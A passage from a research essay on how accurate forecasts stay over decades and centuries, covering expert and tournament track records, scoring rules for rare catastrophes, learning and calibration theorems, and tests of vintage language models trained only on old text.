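It is tempting to use these results to estimate how accurate a forecast about 2500 would be. Tetlock and colleagues fitted straight lines to the errors. On borders the Brier score started at 0.03 and rose by 0.005 a year, which is 2.5 times as fast as on proliferation. It would reach the score of someone who always says 50% when

0.03 + 0.005t = 0.25

which gives t = 44 years. After 194 years the line passes 1, the worst score possible, and by 2500 it stands at 2.4, which is meaningless. The line must fail well before then, since a forecaster with no knowledge at all can still say 50% every time.

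Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve that never goes above 1. On that curve, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50% shortly after the 50-year mark, while proliferation experts' forecasts are still much better than that after 100 years. But the curve keeps climbing towards 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong, so it can't describe a sensible forecaster over centuries either.

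A Brier score also depends on how common the event is, which changes with the horizon. Nine changes in 40 cases over 25 years imply a hazard rate of about 1% a year. If that rate continued, half the borders on the list would have changed after 68 years, and a forecaster who knew only the base rate would score 0.25. After 474 years, about 99% would have changed, and the same forecaster could score less than 0.01 by giving every border a 99% chance of having changed.

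So "Will this border change by 2500?" may be easier to answer than the same question about 2090, but "Where will this border be in 2500?" is much harder. The question about a single authority controlling most nearby star systems is more like the harder one, because it is also about which arrangement will exist at a particular date.

### Economies, energy and population

Some records are long enough to test many decades-long forecasts. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 economic series, each covering about 150 years, from up to 18 countries. They applied simple statistical models to the first 48 years of each series to forecast its average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved forward one year and repeated this until the data ran out.

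Each forecast was a range that should contain the true average 68% of the time. The table shows how often the ranges did so for the typical series, with figures for the middle half of the series in brackets. For steady series such as economic growth, the model assumes that values tend to return to an average. For drifting series such as interest rates, its best guess is the latest value.

| Horizon | Steady series | Drifting series |
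|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 years | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 years | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West conclude that reasonably calibrated forecasts are possible up to 25 years ahead, but they found no model that was well calibrated at 50. The evidence at 50 years is weak because each series is long enough for only two non-overlapping forecasts. The good results are partly due to wide forecast ranges, which for drifting series at 25 years were typically more than six times as wide as those of the simplest model tested. An average over 25 years is also easier to forecast than the value in the 25th year, because good and bad years partly cancel out.

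Energy forecasts were much less accurate. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared old forecasts of US energy use in 2000 with the actual figure of 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). The government's last forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was 201 exajoules. The forecasters had assumed that energy use would keep growing at 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades. After the embargo, people and businesses learned to use energy more efficiently, and growth slowed.

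A forecast that overestimates growth by about 2.4 percentage points a year will be twice the actual figure after 28 years. If the same error continued until 2500, the forecast would be too high by a factor of roughly 100,000.

In 1979, two prominent economists wrongly forecast that energy use in 2000 would be 168 exajoules. The oil and electricity prices they assumed turned out about right, so better price data would not have fixed the forecast. They were wrong about how the economy would respond to those prices.

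A forecast can also be right for the wrong reasons. In 1963 the research group Resources for the Future published a forecast of energy use that was almost exactly right for 1980, but only because it underestimated growth before the 1973 oil embargo and overestimated it afterwards, and the two errors cancelled. Its middle estimate for 2000, 141 exajoules, was too high. The energy analyst Amory Lovins got the total for 2000 almost exactly right, but he wrongly expected that energy use would be falling by then and that nuclear power would have disappeared.

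World population has been much easier to forecast. In 1968 the United Nations projected 5.44 billion people for 1990, and there were about 5.3 billion, according to Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and Global Population Projections*. The longest projection examined in the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review for the US National Academies, was off by only 4% after 40 years. Our World in Data (2023) finds that most UN projections of world population were close several decades ahead.

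These percentages overstate the forecasters' skill a little, because much of the future population is already alive when a forecast is made. There were about 3.5 billion people in 1968, so the UN's error was under 3% of the 1990 total but about 8% of the growth since 1968. Errors for different countries also partly cancel. Bulatao found that about half of the total error in a typical world projection comes from six countries, the three with the largest overestimates and the three with the largest underestimates.

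Projections are less reliable for single countries, and for the very young and the very old. Keilman (1998) reviewed evidence that older forecasts for industrialised countries were useful for perhaps 10 to 15 years, and that more sophisticated methods had helped little.

### What made some outcomes predictable

Craig and colleagues borrow four conditions that must hold before people can test a model and then trust it. The system being modelled must be observable, its structure must stay the same over time, the results must not depend on conditions the model leaves out, and there must be plenty of accurate data. Satellite orbits meet all four conditions, but long-range energy use fails the second and third because people invent new technology and change their behaviour.

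World population is easier to forecast because it changes slowly and forecasters can count most of the people involved in advance. Nuclear proliferation also depends on some stable conditions. A country needs the technical means and a strong motive, and other countries must fail to reassure it or stop it. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the answers to a handful of questions about these conditions could reproduce most of the experts' forecasts. Borders change for many unrelated reasons, so knowing about one dispute is little help in forecasting the next.

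Poast's *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023) adds that non-experts tend to underestimate how hard it is to build a bomb, whereas border disputes take less technical knowledge to understand. That would explain why expertise helped with only one of the subjects, but not why forecasts about borders got worse so much faster, which the variety of causes explains better.

Poast also objects to scoring only whether an event happened, because a good theory often predicts what will happen if a certain condition is met. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale violence. Western and Central Europe did not, but Mearsheimer had assumed that the NATO alliance would dissolve, and it expanded instead. Scoring only the outcome would count the forecast as a failure, even though its condition was never met.

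Forecasts can also change the outcomes they describe. Craig and colleagues point out that a warning about a problem may lead people to prevent it, so the forecast turns out wrong because people acted on it. For example, a government that took seriously a forecast that one authority would control thousands of star systems might pass laws or sign treaties to prevent it.

The question about 2500 combines predictable and unpredictable parts. An interstellar settlement, like a nuclear weapon, has technical requirements that specialists can list. But whether one authority would govern the settlements is closer to a question about borders, and there are no past interstellar settlements from which to calculate a base rate.

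## Whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long ones

AI forecasters have track records over months, and a few dozen people have track records over 25 years. Using either to judge a forecast about the year 2500 assumes that people or AIs who forecast well over one period also do so over a much longer one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about advanced AI, reports that relying on track records can substantially improve accuracy, but describes extending this to long-horizon questions as an open problem.

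### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. Some questions were about the next few years, and others were about catastrophes by 2100.

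By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had resolved, so the organisers could check whether the people who did best on them held distinctive views about 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

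Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

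The biggest surprises were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
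| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, although they had underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. A rule such as "expect faster progress" would have improved their AI forecasts but made their climate forecasts worse.

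### What a correlation near zero can show

The tournament compared forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions with their beliefs about long-term risk, because nobody can yet measure the accuracy of forecasts about 2100. The correlations were near zero, so accurate forecasters were on the whole about as worried as inaccurate ones. People therefore can't settle an argument about long-term risk by pointing to what the best short-range forecasters believe.

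Forecasters who are accurate on short questions may still be better at judging the probability of events by 2100, even if their average forecast is the same as everyone else's. Suppose the right probability for some catastrophe is 10%. Four forecasters who did well on short questions say 8%, 9%, 11% and 12%, while four who did badly say 1%, 2%, 18% and 19%. Both groups average 10%, so accuracy on short questions is uncorrelated with the probability given, but each forecast in the first group is much closer to 10%.

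A strong correlation would also have been hard to interpret. Forecasters who generally expect little change would do well on questions about disasters that did not happen, and would probably estimate low risks for 2100 as well. Those who expect fast AI progress would do well on the AI questions and might estimate higher risks. Neither pattern would show that short-range skill had helped anyone judge 2100, and the two could partly cancel out in the overall correlation.

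Luck also makes the comparison less reliable. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulated tournaments and found that even 100 questions were too few to reveal differences in long-run accuracy, because randomness in the outcomes outweighed them. Suppose lasting differences in skill account for 20% of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would then appear as a correlation of about 0.13 (0.3 × √0.2) between scores and belief. With 169 people, the standard error is about 0.08, so the organisers could easily have missed an effect of that size.

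Short questions may also have been unable to separate the two sides. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who took AI risk very seriously made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. If both sides make similar forecasts for the next three years, the results from those years can't show which side is more accurate.

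The two sides argued for four months and barely changed each other's minds. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is less likely to embarrass them. But people who think AI will become dangerous only after some years would make the same forecasts even without bias, so we can't tell from the short-range results which explanation is right.

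More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030, when the organisers can compare people's accuracy at around three years with their accuracy at around eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### How rankings change with the horizon

Researchers can compare forecasters' accuracy at different horizons once questions at those horizons have resolved. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) made this comparison for language models on prediction-market questions. Some models beat the market when resolution was further away, but the market overtook them close to resolution because traders reacted faster to news. A ranking based only on the final few hours would therefore have put the market ahead of models that were more accurate at longer range.

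Johnson, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts up to five years ahead in *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma*. They gave 12 quarters of a company's accounts, without its name, to three language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and asked them to forecast the next 20 quarters. They compared these models with Forma, a small model they had trained only on financial statements, and scored each by how much of the variation in the accounts' later changes its forecasts explained.

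Forma beat the best language model by 5.5 percentage points on forecasts one quarter ahead and by 15.9 points on forecasts five years ahead. The short-range ranking held at five years, but the short-range gap was a poor guide to how large the gap would be by then. The five-year scores include only companies that were still reporting after five years, so they leave out some of the largest changes a company can go through.

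### Errors too small to score

Yearly risks of 0.1% and 0.2% add up to very different chances of a global catastrophe over centuries, but on one-year questions, forecasters who give those two figures are almost impossible to separate. A wrong probability adds the square of its error to the expected Brier score, so whichever forecaster is wrong expects to lose by

(0.002 − 0.001)² = 0.000001

or one millionth. The table adds a forecaster who thinks the catastrophe is impossible. It assumes that hazard rates stay constant and that the true one is 0.1%.

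| Yearly forecast | Expected one-year penalty | Implied chance within 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 39% |
| 0.2% | 0.000001 | 63% |

Under the Brier scoring rule, a forecaster who says 0% has the same expected score as one who says 0.2%. *The problem with the Brier score* objects that the rule hardly penalises people for giving tiny or zero probabilities when they should give larger ones.

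We can estimate how much evidence it takes to tell a probability of 0.1% a year from one of 0.2%. A question-year is one question followed for one year, and we assume that outcomes are independent. A forecaster who says 0.2% gets a better average score than one who says 0.1% if the event happens in more than 0.15% of question-years.

If the true hazard is 0.1%, we would expect about 16 events in 16,000 question-years, with a standard deviation of 4. The forecaster who says 0.2% would need more than 24 events to win, two standard deviations above the expected number. If the true hazard is 0.2%, the same margin of two standard deviations takes 32,000 question-years. We would then expect about 64 events, with a standard deviation of 8, and the threshold would be 48.

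There is only one world, so a question about a global catastrophe provides one question-year per year. If the event could strike each of 200 countries independently, collecting the evidence would still take 80 to 160 years. Switching to a logarithmic score would still require about 20,000 to 26,000 question-years, because enough events must occur to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.2%.

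By the same arithmetic, distinguishing a hazard rate h from one twice as high takes roughly 16/h to 32/h question-years. A benchmark could distinguish 5% a year from 10% with several hundred questions, but over 500 years both rates make the event almost certain, so the difference hardly matters. The event has between a 10% and 90% chance of happening within 500 years only if the hazard rate is between about 0.02% and 0.46% a year. Distinguishing even the highest rate in that range from its double takes at least 3,500 question-years.

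Averaging over a mixed set of questions makes rare events matter even less. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of 100 questions, half with a base rate of 50% and half with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but only gives the base rate for the rest scores about 0.125. A second forecaster only gives the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the rest, and scores about 0.1. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, but someone worried about rare catastrophes should prefer the first.

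*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives another example of how a good record can mislead. Suppose the world has a 2% chance of a major pandemic or similar catastrophe each year. There is an 82% chance that none will happen within ten years, in which case someone who forecast 0% every year will have a better record than someone who correctly forecast 2%.

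### Learning the next toss but not the long run

The hazard example assumes that forecasters never change their minds. A forecaster who keeps learning from outcomes will eventually get some forecasts right, and mathematicians have worked out which ones. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, explains a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Imagine a forecaster who watches a sequence of outcomes and updates correctly after each one. After n outcomes, let

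d_n = the largest gap between the forecaster's probability and the true probability for any future event

An "event" here can depend on the whole infinite sequence still to come. The theorem guarantees that d_n will almost certainly shrink to zero if the forecaster initially gave a positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive.

This condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) also studied weaker kinds of learning. Strong merging, the kind in the theorem, requires forecasts of the entire future to become right, while weak merging requires this only of near-term forecasts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a converse that Kalai and Lehrer proved. If a forecaster has not ruled out any finite sequence that could occur, strong merging happens only when Blackwell and Dubins's condition holds.

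A coin shows the difference. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, and a forecaster starts by treating every possible bias from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the forecaster's probability of heads on the next toss is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses this is 59.98%, and with more tosses it converges to 60%. Weak merging therefore holds.

The share of heads approaches exactly 60% in the long run with a true probability of 100%. The forecaster spread the initial probability evenly over infinitely many biases, so any exact value got a probability of zero, and updating cannot raise a probability from zero. The gap d_n therefore stays at 1 forever, and strong merging fails.

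Questions less artificial than asking for the exact bias have a similar problem. For example, the forecaster might be asked, after those first 1,000 tosses, whether more than 61% of the next million will be heads. It would say about 25%, though the true probability is practically zero. More data would fix this forecast, but however long the record, some question about a longer run and a threshold closer to 60% would get an answer just as wrong.

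QuantEcon also simulates two forecasters predicting tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts by giving heads an 11% chance and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but they still differ by 23 points on some event in the coin's future.

Strong merging would hold if the forecaster had given a probability above zero to a bias of exactly 60%, for example by choosing from a short list of biases that included it. In real life, it is hard to know whether the truth is on the list. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* suggests that for AI progress it often isn't, and notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long studied risks from AI, failed to predict the rise of large language models.

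Even weak merging needs some regularity. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2014) proves that near-term forecasts become accurate in most periods if the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical patterns do not change over time, but that no amount of data can guarantee that the forecaster will learn to predict long-run events. This limit rarely matters in economic models, where people care mostly about the near future, but it does matter for questions about cosmic allocation, which concern the distant future. The history of technology and government is also hardly stationary.

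### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A forecaster whose near-term forecasts become accurate has learned something about the process, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without learning anything about it. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can make rain forecasts that are calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be.

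The method relies on choosing some forecasts at random. Otherwise an opponent who controlled the weather could ruin the forecaster's calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry the rest of the time. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, prove a version of the result by treating forecasting as a game against this opponent. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could work out the chance of rain each day and report it to, say, the nearest percent, which would keep calibration very good. A standard theorem about two-player games then implies that the forecaster can do just as well with some randomised strategy, without knowing what the opponent will do.

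The worse forecaster can be better calibrated. If dry and rainy days alternate, forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day gives perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Forecasting 10% before each dry day and 90% before each rainy one gives worse calibration but a much better score of 0.01.

Foster and Hart (2026) argue in *Proper Calibeating* that expertise shows up in the discrimination part of the Brier score rather than the calibration part. Good calibration on short questions is therefore weaker evidence of an AI forecaster's expertise than good discrimination is.

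Alvaro Sandroni later proved that the problem extends well beyond calibration. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of outcomes and almost always passes anyone who knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra explain that someone who knows nothing can also pass it, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts in the right way.

An ignorant forecaster's ability to pass a calibration test is less damaging in practice because the forecaster has to know the test and aim to pass it. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) points out that testers can reject an opinion if the forecaster reports it honestly instead of trying to pass. Foster and Vohra describe one test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which is probably impossible on ordinary computers. But developers who train an AI forecaster to do well on a known calibration test would push it towards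 passing that test, whether or not it learned anything else.

Testers can also avoid Sandroni's result by assuming more about the world. Foster and Vohra describe a test that assumes a forecaster can learn the process from data and that new data eventually stop having much effect on predictions about the distant future. The forecaster must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make sharp predictions about future frequencies. Under those assumptions, the test passes forecasters who know the process and fails those who know nothing. But if the process keeps changing in new ways, nobody can honestly name such a date.

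### When the subject changes

Forecasters who understand what has driven events so far may become less accurate when other factors take over. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that this is happening to people with good records on AI. They earned those records when the important developments were technical, and they could do well by extending trends and taking the results seriously. Nardo expects politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture to matter more now, and thinks the same people have been much worse at forecasting those.

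The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then act as agents. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and Nardo counts that prediction as a success.

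But Kokotajlo also expected a large surge of AI propaganda, and thinks he "basically missed" that. He predicted that the internet would split along ideological lines, perhaps with separate versions for religious groups, and that AI persuasion would change people's political views. Nardo counts these as failures. In *AI 2027*, a later forecast, Kokotajlo and his colleagues predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

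This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nearly all the examples come from two forecasts that share an author, and Nardo sorted the claims informally. One of the successes concerned AI companies' revenue, which is as much an economic matter as a technical one. The political claims may also have been less likely to begin with, in which case more of them would fail even if the forecaster understood politics and technology equally well.

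The tournament suggests that different forecasters can have opposite weaknesses. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics, and they gave very low probabilities to the AI results that occurred. A good record is therefore best treated as evidence of a forecaster's skill in a particular subject.

### What might carry over

Many habits that improve short-range forecasts should help at long range too, such as looking up base rates, splitting questions into parts, considering several explanations and compounding yearly risks correctly. Combining people's forecasts helped in the 2022 tournament and helped Tetlock's forecasters over 25 years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes Dan Luu's review of old predictions. Luu found that accurate futurists understood their subjects deeply and tended to learn from past errors,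 while inaccurate ones usually applied a few big ideas to everything. People can look for these differences in a forecaster's short-range record.

Some habits don't transfer, however, such as the preference for the status quo that Metaculus recommends to its bots. *Hurdles* raises the concern that forecasters may pick up such intuitions without knowing where they came from, and so won't know when to stop trusting them. The essay also notes that Samotsvety's forecasters tend to expect more dramatic change from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did, though both groups were chosen for short-range skill.

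Accuracy on short questions is most likely to carry over to long ones when the same mechanism drives both outcomes. Tetlock and colleagues' results fit this, since accuracy fell faster on questions about borders, where experts had no short-run advantage, than on questions about nuclear proliferation, where they did. Base rates help only if there are comparable past cases, and a record of hazard estimates is useful only if enough of the events have happened to test the estimates.

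Some parts of the year-2500 question meet these conditions better than others. The laws of physics will be the same in 2500, so someone who is consistently right about propulsion experiments over the next decade probably knows something relevant to whether ships can cross 79 light years in time. Being right about elections over the same decade is much weaker evidence that someone can predict who would govern 5,000 star systems, because the institutions, and perhaps the kinds of minds running them, could be completely different.

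Even where skill carries over, a good record on short-range questions should be given less weight when judging long-range forecasts. If the correlation between short-range and long-range skill were 0.3, forecasters two standard deviations above average on short questions would be, on average, about 0.6 standard deviations above average on long ones. Nobody has measured that correlation for forecasts of outcomes centuries away.

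## Testing AI forecasters on past decades and simulated histories

Researchers could measure long-range forecasting skill today if they had a capable forecaster with no information about events after, say, 1930. Current AI forecasters are trained on text about later events, and instructing them to ignore it doesn't remove its influence. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites an experiment in which such instructions left a 52% gap between simulated and true ignorance.

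A vintage model avoids this problem because it learns only from text written before a chosen date. Someone could ask a model with a 1930 cutoff how likely India was to become independent by 1980, and score the answer now. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans imagines cutoffs as early as Roman times, but warns that developers would struggle to find enough text and to keep later information out of it.

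The table lists some existing models. Its last column gives the longest horizon anyone could score by the end of 2026.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 96 years |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 113 years |
| Ranke-4B (several versions) | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 to 113 years |
| ChronoGPT (one version a year) | 1999 to 2024 | 1.55 billion | 2 to 27 years |

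Model families with several cutoffs let testers vary the forecast horizon while keeping the question the same. For example, they could ask the earliest and latest versions of Ranke-4B about 1960, which is 47 years after the earliest version's cutoff and 14 years after the latest version's.

### How surprising talkie finds later events

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court rulings. As an early test of how well the model anticipates the future, they measured how low a probability it assigns to descriptions of real events.

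A language model gives a probability to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, and

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

In plain English text, one byte is one character. A 100-character description with a surprise of 1 bit per byte has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. At 1.2 bits per byte, its probability is 2⁻¹²⁰, about a million times smaller.

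Levine and his colleagues calculated this for nearly 5,000 descriptions from the "On This Day" feature of the New York Times and averaged the results by decade. The averages all fell between 0.8 and 1.8 bits per byte. Surprise rose after 1930, was highest for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

It is tempting to conclude that talkie can partly foresee the 1930s and 1940s but not much after that. However, surprise at a sentence is not a probability for an event. Roughly,

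P(sentence) = P(event) × P(wording, given the event)

and the second factor can easily dominate. A model could be certain that someone would launch a satellite in 1957 and still find the word "Sputnik" very surprising.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) shows how much vocabulary can matter. Kocur trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and compared old and new words in matching sentences. For the largest model, the new words were about 3.1 bits per byte more surprising than the old ones. If the difference were similar for talkie and new words made up a tenth of a description, they would add about 0.3 bits per byte, a large part of the range on talkie's chart. The plateau could simply mean that descriptions of events since the 1960s contain a roughly constant share of unfamiliar words.

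Descriptions of recent events may be harder for any model to predict, perhaps because they contain more names. Comparing the results with those of a second model trained on modern text can rule out this other explanation. Levine and his colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but trained it on web pages. They used it to compare general abilities, but it would suit this purpose too.

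Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *A Language Model from 1913*, using their model TypewriterLM and 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. Surprise rose around the cutoff for TypewriterLM and other vintage models, but stayed flat or fell slightly for a modern Llama model. So the rise comes from something missing from the vintage models' training data. But the modern model's training data covers both the events and the vocabulary, so the comparison can't show which of the two the vintage models lack.

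### No scores for real forecasts yet

Users have received odd predictions from talkie. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...*, it predicted that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". But Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data...* reports that it gave another user a prediction that a world war would break out in 1936. It also predicted that the sun would stop shining by 1999.

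When asked about 2026, the model talkie described steamships crossing from London to New York in ten days, although the fastest liners in 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. The model seems to lack information about its cutoff date, so it may have been imitating 19th-century predictions instead of making one from 1930. A tester would need to state the date in each question, then either ask for probabilities or repeat the question many times and count the answers.

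No one seems to have published a study that scores a vintage model's probabilities on questions about events decades ahead. Luo and colleagues list such forecasts among possible uses, and Levine and colleagues plan more tests. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticizes the talkie announcement for making assertive claims about prediction without giving other researchers what they need to reproduce the experiment.

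The closest existing test is *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which gives talkie a Brier score for knowledge of its own period rather than for forecasts. Its 866 questions ask, for example, how an Indian historian would have answered a question in 1922. A model does well if it gives the authentic answer a higher probability than false or anachronistic ones. Talkie scored 0.157 and its modern twin 0.163 (lower is better).

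Arunkumar and colleagues get a number from a small model by asking it a question with two possible one-word answers and comparing the probabilities it gives to each. They ask the question in three wordings, subtract the model's bias towards one answer when it has nothing to read, and discard the result if the three results disagree. Testers could use a similar method to get real forecasts, with questions such as "Will India be independent by 1980?"

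### Later text in old books

Any test of talkie has to account for leaked information from after its training cutoff. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was elected in 1932, and listed some of his laws. Levine and colleagues report that it can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

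Most of this leakage probably comes from misdated documents and from introductions or footnotes that editors added to old books. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that began before 1913 and continued after it. The catalogue listed later volumes under the first volume's date. Kocur checked where documents came from and found 13 scans from collections of modern editions, which the catalogue dates had not revealed.

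Kocur estimates that later writing still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the Polish collection after filtering. The same share of talkie's training text would be roughly 100 million to 1 billion tokens. The remaining later writing is especially bad for a forecasting test because editors tend to mention the most important later events in their notes, and testers are most likely to ask about those events.

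Training a vintage model to hold a conversation can add more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this kind of training. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in old documents, though they still used modern models to write some questions and filter the results. Talkie's base version is probably the safest choice for forecasting because it did not go through conversational training.

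### Telling memory from foresight

Luo and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could recall events from their list. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 later ones. When the researchers counted correct details regardless of the year, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%.

That suggests little leakage, but a model could fail this test and still contain vague information about a huge war in the 1940s, which would help it answer many forecasting questions. The test is also uninformative about weak models. TimeCapsuleLLM, which has 1.2 billion parameters, got no years right even for events before its cutoff, so its failure on later events isn't evidence against leakage.

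Another way to test whether a model has memorized past outcomes is to give it only a date and ask what happened. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether the US economy grew at an annual rate of more than 2% in each quarter from 2000 to 2024. They measured how often a model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen strong quarter than to a weak one, which would be 50% of the time with random guessing.

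Seven modern models scored 66% to 83%, but they seem to have remembered the outcomes. A version of ChronoGPT with a 2011 cutoff still scored 64%, and about 60% on the quarters after its cutoff, whose outcomes it could not have known. On a test about interest-rate changes, a different set of models, each trained only on earlier text, scored 79%. Arunkumar and colleagues don't know how the models did this. Models can learn associations, such as between certain kinds of dates and growth, that happen to match what came later.

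Even a vintage model with no leaks could beat chance without foresight, so testers should compare it with simple rules such as "the trend continues". They should also compare models that may have been trained on the answers with models that can't have been. Six of the seven modern models did significantly better than a series of ChronoGPT versions, each trained only on earlier text.

Forecast accuracy alone probably won't reveal a leak. Arunkumar and colleagues used models' readings of central-bank documents to help estimate economic growth. With models that could have known the outcomes, the effect ranged from a 0.9% increase in error to a 3.4% reduction. But with only 50 quarters of data, the test couldn't reliably detect an improvement smaller than about 9% to 13%.

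### Questions written with hindsight

Benchmarks of current models can give away answers through their choice of questions, and the problem gets worse over decades. Talkie's test describes only events that happened. If someone turned the descriptions into yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always said yes would get a perfect score. Adding events that never happened would help, but the real ones would still cover subjects that an editor now knows to be important. Asking someone in 1930 whether people will land on the Moon by 1970 suggests that the idea is worth taking seriously.

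Luo and colleagues' recall test has a further bias, because they kept only events that a modern Gemini model could describe and date correctly.

One solution is to ask the same question about every case on a list made before the cutoff, such as whether each country's 1930 borders would change by 1980. Tetlock and colleagues did something similar with the countries in their study. Another is to take questions from newspapers of the time, or have the vintage model write them. But people in 1930 would not have asked which countries would have nuclear weapons by 1980, because nuclear fission was not discovered until 1938. A fair list would therefore leave out some of the century's most important developments.

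Testers could measure that omission by having a vintage model write a thousand questions about the next 50 years, then checking how many of the events that historians now consider most important were covered. If the questions covered very few, a good score on today's questions about 2500 might not mean much, because the events that decide who controls the stars may be ones no one has thought to ask about.

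### One century and small models

Even with perfect questions and no leaks, testers can score vintage models only on the one history that happened, and many of its outcomes are correlated. A forecaster in 1930 who expected another world war would have had an advantage on questions about Germany's borders, the British Empire, the United Nations and the atomic bomb.

There are also few separate periods to test. Models with cutoffs in 1846 and 1936 would cover two 90-year periods without overlap. A third period would need a model with a cutoff in 1756, but most of the text in Luo and colleagues' collection dates from after 1800. Testing forecasts as far ahead as the year-2500 question would require a model trained only on text from before 1552.

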